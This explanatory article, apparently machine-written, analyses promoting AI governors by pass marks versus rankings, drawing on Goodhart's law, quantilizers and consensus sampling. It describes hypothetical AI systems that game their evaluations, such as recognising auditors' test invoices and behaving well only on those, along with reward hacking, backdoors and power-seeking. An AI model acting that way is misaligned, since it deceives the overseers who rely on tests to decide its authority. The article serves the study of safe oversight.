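# Granting authority to AI by pass marks instead of rankings

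## What does it mean to promote an AI by a bar instead of by rank?

An AI governor is an AI system that holds, or is a candidate for, authority to make public or institutional decisions. An institution can grant this authority in stages, starting the system on something small, watching how it performs, and extending its powers if the results are good.

A city might give an AI system authority over its budget in three stages. In the first, the system drafts the budget and city staff check every line before the council votes. In the second, it pays small bills on its own, up to perhaps $5,000 each. In the third, it signs contracts worth millions. Before each step up, the city has to decide whether the system has earned more authority, so it needs some kind of score. Suppose auditors mark every candidate from 0 to 100, based on how well it forecast revenue and how many of its decisions they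 had to correct. Five systems from five developers score 71, 74, 78, 83 and 96.

The city can use these scores to decide on a promotion in two ways. Under ranked promotion, it gives authority to the highest scorer, here the system that scored 96. Under a bar (a threshold or pass mark), it sets a standard in advance, say 75, and any system that reaches it is eligible, as three of the five are here. Because a ranking fixes the number of winners, the score needed to win depends on the other candidates, and some system wins even in a year when all of them are poor. With a bar, the number of eligible systems can vary from none to all five.

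The argument for the bar starts from a worry about the system that scored 96. It may be the best of the five, but it may also have an exploit, a way to score highly without the quality the score is meant to measure. Under a ranking, the city has to choose it either way, and every developer learns that the way to win is to score even higher. With a bar at 75, a developer gains nothing by raising a passing score to 96.

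### Handovers already under discussion

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. Handing off trust means putting an AI system where it could do you serious harm if it chose to, and relying on it not to. Handing off decisions means letting the system make the choices in practice, even if a human still signs off on them. The essay compares the second case to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, you would study the vizier.

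The city places its trust in the system at the second or third stage, when the system gets access to the accounts. But the council may hand over decisions at the first stage, if it gets into the habit of approving whatever draft it receives. The system can therefore gain real authority before the official stages grant it.

The two handoffs also call for different evidence. In another of the essay's comparisons, a nonprofit's board may be certain that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still be right not to hire that person because their attitude to risk differs from the board's. One commenter on the essay added that a full handoff of decisions goes well only if the AI systems are competent at tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as setting a company's safety strategy. This is a problem for any promotion rule based on scores, because good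 tests are hardest to write for those tasks. Another commenter found the terms unclear, because a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, yet it seems strange to say that the shareholders have handed off trust to them. The essay grants that both handoffs are matters of degree.

*Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to guide the training of its Claude models, asks Claude to defer to human oversight for as long as people cannot verify whether an AI's values and capabilities "meet the bar" for trusting its judgment with a given set of powers. Anthropic foresees AI agency expanding step by step as trust grows, and it undertakes to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". In this account, trust comes from direct checks, a track record, or both. The company's announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), warns that training may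 fall short of these aims, which is a reason to want the checks. The bar here is a level of verified trustworthiness. A city would have to turn it into a pass-or-fail test, and much can go wrong in doing so.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a bar for each action instead of each system. An AI agent may act alone only if there is enough confidence that the action satisfies conditions of meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional policy. More serious actions never require less confidence. For example, an order for stationery might need 80% and a bridge contract 99%. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes making permission depend on current evidence, so a system that is able to act and has legitimate access may still have to stop when conditions change. Utah is already running a pilot of AI prescription renewals.

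Whether AI should govern at all became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had spoken publicly against such a handover. Proponents point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The bar in that argument is the safety record of human drivers.

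Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to attribute the idea to him. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post at length. He argued that a society should not give up self-determination even if autocracy produced better decisions, and that this case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and called his view on the latter mixed. Axios stood by its story, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

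If Amodei's objection holds, it applies to every promotion rule, because a system could clear any bar the city sets without the residents having agreed to be governed by it. But his distinction between tasks and government is hard to apply to the budget example. The stages run from paying an invoice, which looks like a task, to deciding whether the money goes to roads or to libraries, which looks like government, with no obvious point where one becomes the other.

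AI may also gain authority without any test. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how competition could cause this in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. If human involvement only slows a business down, he argues, its managers have a powerful reason to give up control. Promotion by bar or by rank requires an institution that can still refuse to give an AI more authority.

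### How a score loses its link with quality

The auditors' mark is a measure, the score on which promotion depends. What the city cares about is true quality: how well the system would in fact use the authority. Nobody can observe that in advance. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the relation in the simplest possible form,

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. The 96 might be a true 80 with a discrepancy of +16, and the 83 a true 84 with a discrepancy of −1. In that case the ranking picks the worse of the two.

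Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with true quality once people or systems select on it or aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to a later reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern made popular. The expected damage depends on how the discrepancies between the measure and true quality are distributed. In the 2024 model, the effect is very weak if the discrepancies follow a bell curve. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of true quality, very large discrepancies are common enough that, among the highest scorers, a higher score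 goes with lower quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link can break.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that height correlates with skill at basketball, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. In the city example, the system that scored 96 was good but also had an easy test year, so once in office it performs like an 85. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to overcome, because a judge who knows how noisy the test is can use Bayes' rule to mark down high scores.

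In extremal Goodhart, a score correlates with quality over the ordinary range but not outside it. Among ordinary candidates, those that spend less tend to manage better, but the candidate that spends the least does so by leaving burst water mains unrepaired. Marking down high scores helps little here, because the behaviour changes sharply at a point where the judge has no earlier cases to learn from.

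Causal Goodhart occurs when the judge rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems optimized against an imperfect automatic judge, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the judge may learn to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. In the city example, a developer notices that good budgets come with long explanatory notes and makes its system write longer notes.

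In adversarial Goodhart, the candidate manipulates the measure itself. For example, the system recognizes the auditors' test invoices and is scrupulous only with those. According to the 2022 study, the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and its results might not carry over to models that were capable of them.

The first two forms can mislead a judge even when the candidates don't respond to the test, while the adversarial form requires a person or system that does. Causal failures can arise with or without such a response, since a judge may select long notes that were already there or a developer may add them to win.

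### Settling for good enough

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of all four forms depends on how much power goes into optimizing the stand-in score, so they expect AI to make the problem worse. An obvious response is to use less power.

An older version of this idea comes from Herbert Simon, the American economist and theorist of organizations, who used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Manheim applies this to measurement and suggests using a score as a minimum standard instead of a quantity to maximize. He argues that salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a set figure are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or bully customers than those who gain from every extra sale.

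The corresponding idea in AI safety is mild optimization, which means limiting how hard a system pursues a goal so that it rarely chooses extreme and untested options. According to *Embedded Agency*, this is desirable because typical options avoid the extremal failure, and optimizing too hard takes you out of the typical range. One formal version is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted pool.

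Satisficing does not guarantee mildness. A rule that accepts any score above 75 also accepts the system that scored 96, even with its burst water mains, and does not consider how a system got its score. If the city took the first system to pass, and the quickest way to pass was to use an exploit, the city would be satisficing but would choose badly. To count as mild, a bar must also make extreme candidates unlikely to be chosen.

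Manheim expects some gaming to continue under pass marks. He cites an example from Steven Shorrock about a limit meant to keep airline crews from working too many hours. Airlines, which now had to count the hours, treated the limit as a target and scheduled crews as close to it as they could. Manheim thinks crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

### Pressure from the judge and pressure on the candidate

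Two different things go by the name of pressure in this debate, and a bar acts on them differently.

Selection pressure is how strongly the judge's rule favours candidates with unusually high scores. With the same five scores and one post to fill, ranked promotion always chooses the system that scored 96, while a lottery among the three systems that reached 75 chooses it one time in three. If that system's score rests on an exploit, the lottery cuts the city's risk from it by two thirds, even if the city never detects the exploit.

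Incentive pressure acts on the candidate. It is how much the chance of promotion rises if the candidate raises its score a little. The system itself need not want anything for this to matter, because the developer decides which version to submit, and a training process that rewards passing will favour whatever passes. Under the bar, the 83 and the 96 gain nothing from another point. The 71 gains nothing from one point either, though it would from four. For the 74, one more point is the difference between no chance and a place in the draw. Under the ranking, that same point would have been worthless to it, 22 points behind the leader. (In a real contest developers do not know their rivals' scores, so under a ranking each extra point buys most of them a small improvement in their chances.)

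A bar may lower selection pressure without lowering incentive pressure, and it may raise incentive pressure for a candidate just short of the mark. The developer whose system scored 74 needs one more point, and the city's rule treats a point gained through a small exploit the same as one gained by building a better system. Whether bars reduce the total pressure on a measure or concentrate it around the pass mark depends on how institutions, developers and AI systems behave, which the definitions cannot settle.

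## How does choosing at random above a bar limit harm?

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, turned this kind of lottery among passing systems into a general mathematical rule called the quantilizer. She proved a limit on the harm it can add. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, presents the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing.

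Taylor designed the rule for an AI system choosing among its own actions. A city choosing among AI systems can also use the rule, but its guarantee then depends on conditions that a promotion scheme can easily break.

### How a quantilizer chooses

The rule needs a base pool P, a measure and a fraction q. The pool is a set of options, each with a probability. For example, it could be the road repair plans that experienced city officials might write, each weighted by how likely the officials are to write it. Suppose the measure is the money a plan is expected to save. The system then takes four steps.

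1. It scores every plan in the pool by expected savings.
2. It sorts the plans from the highest score to the lowest.
3. It goes down the list until the plans it has covered make up a fraction q of the pool's total probability.
4. It draws one of those plans at random, in proportion to their probabilities in the pool.

With q = 0.1, the system picks from the top 10% of what officials might have done. With q = 1, it imitates them. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes close to maximizing, but it still can't pick a plan that no official would ever write, because such a plan has zero probability at every value of q.

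### Why harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q

Write P(a) for the probability of an option a in the pool, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The options in the top fraction have a total probability of q. To make their chances add up to 1, the rule divides each of them by q, so an option in the top fraction has Q(a) = P(a)/q. An option below the line has Q(a) = 0. If an option straddles the line, only the part of its probability above the line counts, which gives it less than P(a)/q. In every case

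Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this as a lemma. Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does, on any scale that never goes below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality pointing the same way, and adding up over all options gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a) = E_P[c]/q,

where E_Q[c] is the expected harm under the quantilizer and E_P[c] the expected harm under the pool. Choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times the pool's expected harm, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

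Nobody has to know what c is. The city doesn't have to list the ways a repair plan could go wrong, because the same limit covers burst water mains, bribery and harms nobody thought of. The city only needs to be confident that officials' plans do little harm on average.

The quantilizer does as much harm as the limit allows only if all the harm comes from plans in the top fraction. If harmful plans are equally common at every score, it does no more harm than the officials do.

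Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit achieves a higher expected score. The limit caps each option's probability at P(a)/q, so a rule scores highest by giving the top options their maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Exceeding the cap is risky even for one option. If a rule makes one plan 50 times as likely as it was in the pool, and all the harm lies in that plan, the expected harm is 50 times as large.

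A plain satisficer has no such limit. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) sets out the standard version, which keeps the first good-enough option it finds. Suppose one official in a million would propose closing every bridge to save on repairs, and that plan is the first good-enough one a satisficer finds. The plan's probability rises from one in a million to certainty. As MIRI points out, a satisficer might even build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a target. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if the people in its pool would rarely do so.

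### One exploiter in a thousand

Suppose one candidate in every 1,000 has an exploit that gives it the top score. If the city tests 1,000 candidates and picks the highest scorer, it avoids an exploiter only when none of them has the exploit. The chance of that is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the city picks an exploiter about 63% of the time.

If it instead draws at random from the top 10%, it picks from 100 candidates, of whom one on average is an exploiter. The risk of picking an exploiter is therefore about 1%, ten times their share of the pool, as the formula allows.

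| Candidates tested | Risk if the city takes the top scorer | Risk if it draws from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

With ten candidates, picking at random from the top 10% is the same as picking the top scorer, since the top 10% is a single system. The two rules differ more as the number of candidates grows, because the top scorer is then more likely to be a system that exploits the test. A developer that privately tests 1,000 versions and submits the one with the best score has ranked them before the city sees any.

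### From actions to candidates

The rule can be applied to promotion by treating AI systems as the options and the population of systems that developers submit as the base pool. The fraction q is then the share of systems that reach the bar. The city can choose at random among the systems that pass or, equivalently, take the first one to pass if candidates arrive in random order.

If 1,000 candidates are shuffled and the 900 that would fail are crossed out, the remaining 100 are still in random order, so each has a 1 in 100 chance of being the first to pass. The same holds for an endless stream of candidates. If system a would pass, the chance that it is tested first is P(a). The chance that the first candidate fails and the second is a is (1 − q)P(a), where q is the chance that a candidate passes. The chance that a comes third, after two failures, is (1 − q)²P(a), and so on. The sum is P(a)/q,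 the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the same step for a related rule, in which each round has the same distribution of results, given that the process has reached it.

Taking the first system to pass also saves work, since at a 10% pass rate the city tests ten systems on average instead of 1,000. But developers do not arrive in random order. One that has obtained the test invoices may be ready months before one that is building a better system, so the first to pass is more likely to be an exploiter. The city could avoid this by setting a closing date and testing the entries in random order.

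Taylor's rule fixes q, the top share of candidates it draws from, while a fixed bar sets the score and lets q depend on how many candidates reach it. If half of them pass, no system is more than twice as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the whole pool. If one in 1,000 passes, that limit rises to 1,000 times. A city that raises the bar out of caution therefore weakens this particular guarantee, and if only one system passes, it is certain to be chosen.

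The limit also applies to each post separately. If the city promotes every system that passes, an exploiter that passes is certain to get authority, no matter how many honest systems also get it.

### When developers change the pool

Developers can see the bar and train their systems to pass it, which changes the pool of candidates. This differs from an AI system choosing among officials' habits, which don't change in anticipation of the choice.

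Suppose such training raises the share of exploiters from one in 1,000 to 10% of the pool. All of them pass, and so do 10% of the honest systems. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 exploiters and 90 honest systems pass, so a random passer is an exploiter about 53% of the time. The formula still holds, since 10% divided by the 19% pass rate is about 53%. But it only limits the risk relative to the share of exploiters in the pool, and that share is now a hundred times higher.

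The table gives the chance that a random passer is an exploiter, if every exploiter passes.

| Exploiters in the pool | Half of honest systems pass | 10% of honest systems pass | 1% of honest systems pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

A stricter bar makes things worse in every row because it removes honest systems and leaves the exploiters, whose scores do not depend on quality. This would change if the stricter test also caught some exploits, but the protection would then come from the better test, not the random draw.

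*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems gain high scores without doing what their designers wanted, treats limiting drift from a trusted reference as a central remedy. It also warns that optimizing less strongly for an unreliable signal does not make the signal reliable. For the city, the reference is whatever the developers chose to submit. A lottery reduces the selection pressure on that pool, but developers' incentives have already shaped it.

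### Copies of one model

A lottery helps when only some of the candidates have a given flaw. Suppose instead that all 1,000 candidates are versions of one model, which may have learned to recognize the auditors' test invoices. Either every candidate has this exploit or none does, so the city's risk is the chance that the original model has it. Choosing among 1,000 candidates then protects the city no more than having only one. Five systems from five developers can have the same problem if all five developers started from one freely available model.

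A pool built from human behaviour can also have too little variety. A very accurate model of one official might predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

Kalai and colleagues study a related problem, in which some models in a group are safe but nobody knows which. Their method, consensus sampling, runs for up to R rounds. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and calculates each model's probability of producing that output. It then divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. The result is the chance that it accepts the output. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

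For example, suppose four models are drafting a contract and three of them are safe. The corrupt one inserts a fraudulent clause half the time, and each of the others would write that clause one time in 10,000. The three lowest probabilities average 0.01% and all four average about 12.5%, so the method accepts the clause less than one time in 1,000 when it comes up. The method always accepts a clause that all four models were equally likely to write.

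Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This has the same form as Taylor's limit, but it compares against the safest members of the group instead of the whole pool, so one very bad model cannot weaken it. The method is useful only if safe models often give similar answers. Even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method keeps declining to answer. It also fails if all the models share the same flaw. The researchers expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker would have to plant in several models separately, while a jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safety training and sometimes works on many models at once.

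*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up, describes the method as one for groups with more safe models than unsafe ones. It proposes a variant that records failed rounds and uses them to identify which models are unsafe on a particular task.

Consensus sampling chooses outputs, so a city could use it more easily for single decisions than for appointing a governor. The city could pay a bill automatically only if several independently built systems would pay it, and send all other bills to a person.

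### Pools that nobody has reason to trust

Taylor's guarantee is useful if people already know that the pool is fairly safe. City officials have a long record, so auditors can estimate how often their decisions go badly wrong, but AI governors have almost no record. If nobody knows how much harm a typical submitted system would do, a limit of ten times that harm could allow anything from a few lost invoices to a bankrupt city.

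*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes two problems with judging a system against one reference policy (a fixed way of behaving). The reference may be quite good, so a system can do worse without being harmful, and a single comparison doesn't show whether it did slightly worse or much worse.

A poor pool also limits what the city can gain. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a penalty for straying from a reference policy works well only if either the reference or the measure is good enough. Otherwise, a strong penalty keeps the system at the reference's level, and a weak one lets it exploit faults in the measure.

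### When quantilizing beats imitation and maximizing

Carey compares three strategies: imitating the people in the pool, maximizing the measure, and quantilizing. In his model, true performance is the score on the measure plus a hidden part that the measure leaves out. He assumes that the hidden part lowers the true performance of people in the pool by at most k points on average, because a teacher may forget to write a requirement into the score but will mostly respect it in practice. He then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed result if the hidden part is as unfavourable as this assumption allows.

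Suppose first that the hidden part can only be a loss, of any size. A quantilizer then guarantees its average score minus k/q. If the officials' plans average 60 points and their hidden losses average 1 point, imitating the officials guarantees 59 points.

| Strategy | Average score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the officials | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| Draw from the top 50% | 70 | 2 | 68 |
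| Draw from the top 10% | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Draw from the top 1% | 90 | 100 | −10 |

Here the top 10% is the best of the four choices. Maximizing has no guarantee, because the one plan it selects could have an unlimited hidden loss. With other numbers imitation might be better, for instance if the best plans scored only slightly higher than typical ones.

The result changes if the measure can also miss large benefits. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, Carey shows that either maximizing or imitation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Large gains in the pool may cancel out large losses. If half the officials' plans have a hidden benefit of 100 points and the other half a hidden loss of 100, the average is zero and the pool looks harmless, but the top-scoring plans may all come from the bad half. MIRI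 lists this among the limits of Taylor's work, noting that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. The assumption therefore suits paying invoices better than deciding whether to build a hospital.

Carey also tested the idea in three simulated games with a deliberately faulty measure. In a driving game, the measure rewarded moving to the right, when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In a game with a hopping robot, it rewarded leaning forward instead of staying upright and moving ahead. In a pinball game, the measure was the ordinary score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring of 901 human games for driving, 3,835 for hopping and 380 for pinball.

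In all three games, the maximizer found a way to score highly while performing badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer that drew on the top 1% was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers and had only a sample of the pool, so their results could fall below the guarantee.

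An earlier experiment, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), had a clearer outcome. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. Between one and four of them had a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring the most reward, could not overcome the fault, while quantilizing helped. The setup was close to ideal for a random draw, because it had only one bad square among several good ones.

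### Repeated choices and the search for power

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q applies to a single draw. If a system draws each of two decisions from the top eighth, a particular pair of actions can become 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely as in the pool, and the expected harm from that pair can grow by the same factor.

Promotion in stages has this problem too. Suppose the same pool, with one exploiter in 1,000, goes through three stages. If exploiters pass every stage and 10% of the honest systems that reach each stage pass it, regardless of earlier results, exploiters make up about 1% of the systems that pass the first stage, 9% after the second and 50% after the third. Honest systems that have passed once would probably pass again more often than that, so the exploiters' share would grow more slowly. But three similar tests in a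 row can still concentrate the systems that can beat that kind of test.

A system choosing actions can instead treat each whole series of decisions as a single option and draw once from the top fraction of these series, which restores the original limit. However, *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* points out that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations a system can meet, so a simple version of this method quickly becomes too much to compute.

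Another objection is that choosing at random from the top fraction may still favor keeping power. A system that keeps its resources and stays switched on can reach more outcomes than one that doesn't. If the pool weights all outcomes equally, then for most goals the top fraction will consist mostly of outcomes in which the system has kept its power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this argument to quantilizers with a uniform pool. Taylor's pool need not be uniform, though. If officials almost never try to seize control of the water company, a system that draws from the top 10% of their actions will do so at most ten times as often as they do. The objection is therefore much weaker when the pool reflects what trusted people tend to do than when it gives equal weight to everything a system could do.

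### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

Aspiration-based designs are meant to avoid maximizing while relying less on luck. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give a system a set of acceptable results instead of a score to raise. One of their examples is to buy ten oranges or apples in total for at most one euro each.

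The system uses a model of its environment to work out which results would still be possible after each action. It can pick a candidate action by any criterion, such as how safe the action looks. If that action would move the expected result away from the target, the system chooses at random between it and others that would move the result the opposite way. Suppose a city wants to spend $10 million on roads. The system can give equal odds to an action expected to lead to $12 million in spending and one expected to lead to $8 million, so that the average is $10 million. After each step, the system adjusts its target for the remaining steps.

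Dima and colleagues prove that, if the system's model of its environment is correct, this meets the target on average whenever the target is achievable. A city that meets its target on average could still overspend in half of all years, so they suggest preferring actions that keep the variation small.

The main attraction is that many courses of action meet the same target, so the system can choose among them on grounds of safety. Dima and colleagues suggest that it avoid situations from which it could throw its environment into disorder, and that it stay close to a default way of behaving. They advise against maximizing scores on these criteria too, and favour a random choice weighted towards safer actions. This partly answers the worry about power, because safety no longer depends on dangerous plans being rare. It does not provide Taylor's limit on unknown harms, because a safety criterion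 covers only what its designers thought to include.

The approach is also hard to apply to current AI. The informal introduction to these designs assumes that people write the decision procedure by hand rather than letting it emerge from training, which rules out a system that is a single large neural network. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an early attempt at a version that learns, the method showed promise in simple problems of choosing repeatedly among a few options with uncertain payoffs but fell short in more complex settings. Dima and colleagues later reported encouraging preliminary results for learning with a single measure.

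A city could accept only scores between 75 and 90 and investigate anything higher. That would stop the system that scored 96. But a developer who knows the upper limit, and whose exploit can produce any score, will submit a system that scores 85.

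## How much weaker is selection by a bar than selection of the top scorer?

Comparing the two rules on the same set of systems isolates selection pressure. The candidates have the same abilities and flaws under either rule, so the only difference is which of them gets the post.

### Measuring selection in bits

Selection makes some candidates more likely to get the post than they would be in a random draw from the pool. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the size of this change. To calculate it, one takes each candidate the rule might choose and divides their chance of selection under the rule by their chance in a random draw, then averages the logarithms of these ratios.

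When a fraction q of the pool passes the bar and one passer is chosen at random, each passer is 1/q times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from the whole pool. The strength of the selection is therefore log₂(1/q) bits, which is one bit if half the pool passes and about 3.3 bits if only the top 10% does.

The usual formula for the strength of selecting the best of n candidates is ln(n) − (n−1)/n, in natural units (dividing by 0.693 gives bits). With 1,000 candidates it gives 5.91 natural units, or about 8.5 bits. A bar that one in 1,000 candidates passes gives 10 bits, which is more because the best of 1,000 candidates is not always good enough to pass that bar. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is an upper bound in general and exact if no two candidates ever tie.

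On this scale, a bar that 10% of candidates pass selects about as strongly as taking the best of 26, and a bar that one in 368 passes selects about as strongly as taking the best of 1,000. Whether a bar is weaker than taking the top scorer therefore depends on its pass rate. A bar that one candidate in 1,000 passes selects more strongly than taking the best of 1,000.

Two rules that apply the same number of bits of selection can carry different risks, because bits are an average. Drawing at random from the top 10% makes an exploiter with a top score 10 times as likely to get the post as a random draw from all candidates would. Taylor proved that this is the limit for quantilizers. Picking the best of 26 makes the exploiter up to 26 times as likely to get it.

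### What the bar gives up when errors follow a bell curve

In the simplest case, true quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The city sees only their sum. Since both vary equally, on average half of any score above the average is quality and half is error.

The highest of 1,000 such scores is on average 4.58 above the mean, with an expected 2.29 from true quality and 2.29 from error. A score drawn at random from the top 10% is on average 2.48 above the mean, with an expected 1.24 from each.

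| Rule | Strength in bits | Expected true quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw from the top 50% | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Draw from the top 10% | 3.3 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Draw from the top 1% | 6.6 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Best of 1,000 | 8.5 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Draw from the top 0.1% | 10.0 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

Suppose the average system is worth 70 points on the auditors' scale, with a standard deviation of 5 for quality and 5 for error. The top scorer among 1,000 then scores about 93 and is worth 81. A random system from the top 10% scores about 82 and is worth 76. The top scorer's mark is further from its true worth, but the top scorer is still the better governor by about five points, and it would beat the random passer about five times in six. Lowering the 93 to 81 to allow for error doesn't change the order of the candidates.

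*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general version. If the correlation between the measure and true quality is ρ, a share ρ² of the top scorer's advantage is real and the rest is error. At a correlation of 0.9, 81% is real. The paper calls the rest "pure gaming", which is misleading here because no candidate in the model is gaming anything, though some are lucky. The top scorer's error and true quality both grow without limit as the number of candidates increases.

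With errors like these, then, the bar simply gives quality away. The case for it has to rest on errors of another kind.

### When very large errors are common

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly very large values become rare. In a bell curve they become rare extremely fast, so an error of more than four standard deviations is over 40 times rarer than one of more than three. In a heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 31 may be almost as common as one of 30.

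*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) studies this with a model of firms that also suits AI governors. Half the pool is skilled, skill adds one point to performance, and luck adds the rest. The paper compares luck that follows a bell curve with luck that follows a very heavy-tailed distribution, the t-distribution with one degree of freedom. The model gives the following results when applied to a single bar.

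| Rule | Skilled share, bell-curve error | Skilled share, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the top 50% | 69% | 65% |
| Draw from the top 10% | 87% | 57% |
| Draw from the top 1% | 95% | 51% |
| Draw from the top 0.1% | 97% | 50% |
| Best of 1,000 | 97% | 50% |

With heavy-tailed error, the best possible bar lets through a little over a third of the pool, and two thirds of those who pass are skilled. Any stricter bar does worse, and the top scorer of 1,000 is no more likely to be skilled than unskilled. A skilled candidate needs one point less luck than an unskilled one to reach the same score, but that difference hardly matters at a score of 30. Denrell and colleagues proved that the skilled share falls back to its level in the pool exactly when the error is "long-tailed", a class that includes the log-normal distribution and power laws. An earlier paper by two of them, *Top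 performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012), showed that a very high result can be a worse sign of ability than a moderately high one.

### Weak, strong and infinite Goodhart

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how the damage depends on the tail. They keep only the top fraction α of candidates by the measure and ask whether a higher score still goes with higher quality among those candidates as α shrinks towards zero. They distinguish three outcomes.

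In weak Goodhart, further selection stops improving expected quality. For example, quality might be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an exponential error that averages 0.1. The error's tail is heavier than a bell curve's but not heavy in the strict sense. Expected quality is then 0.90 whether we select the top 10%, the top 1%, or the single best of 1,000, so selecting by ranking or by a bar yields equally good governors.

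Normal errors also count as weak in this scheme because the correlation among top candidates goes to zero, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls this case "benign" because true quality keeps rising even as the correlation fades. The result holds when quality and error are related, provided both are normal and quality varies more than error does.

In strong Goodhart, the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality, which makes higher scores go with lower quality among the top candidates. Under a power law, the larger the error a candidate must have had, the further the error probably exceeded that minimum. With one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use, an error known to be at least 3 averages 5, and an error known to be at least 6 averages 10. If the bar is 10, a candidate worth 7 needs an error of at least 3 to pass, so its average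 score when it passes is 12. A candidate worth 4 needs an error of at least 6, so its average score when it passes is 14. The weaker candidate passes less often but tends to score higher when it does, so a city would do better to draw at random among those that pass than to take the top scorer.

As the bar rises in this example, expected quality first goes up, then drops sharply, and ends at the average of the whole pool. It does not fall below that average as long as error is independent of quality.

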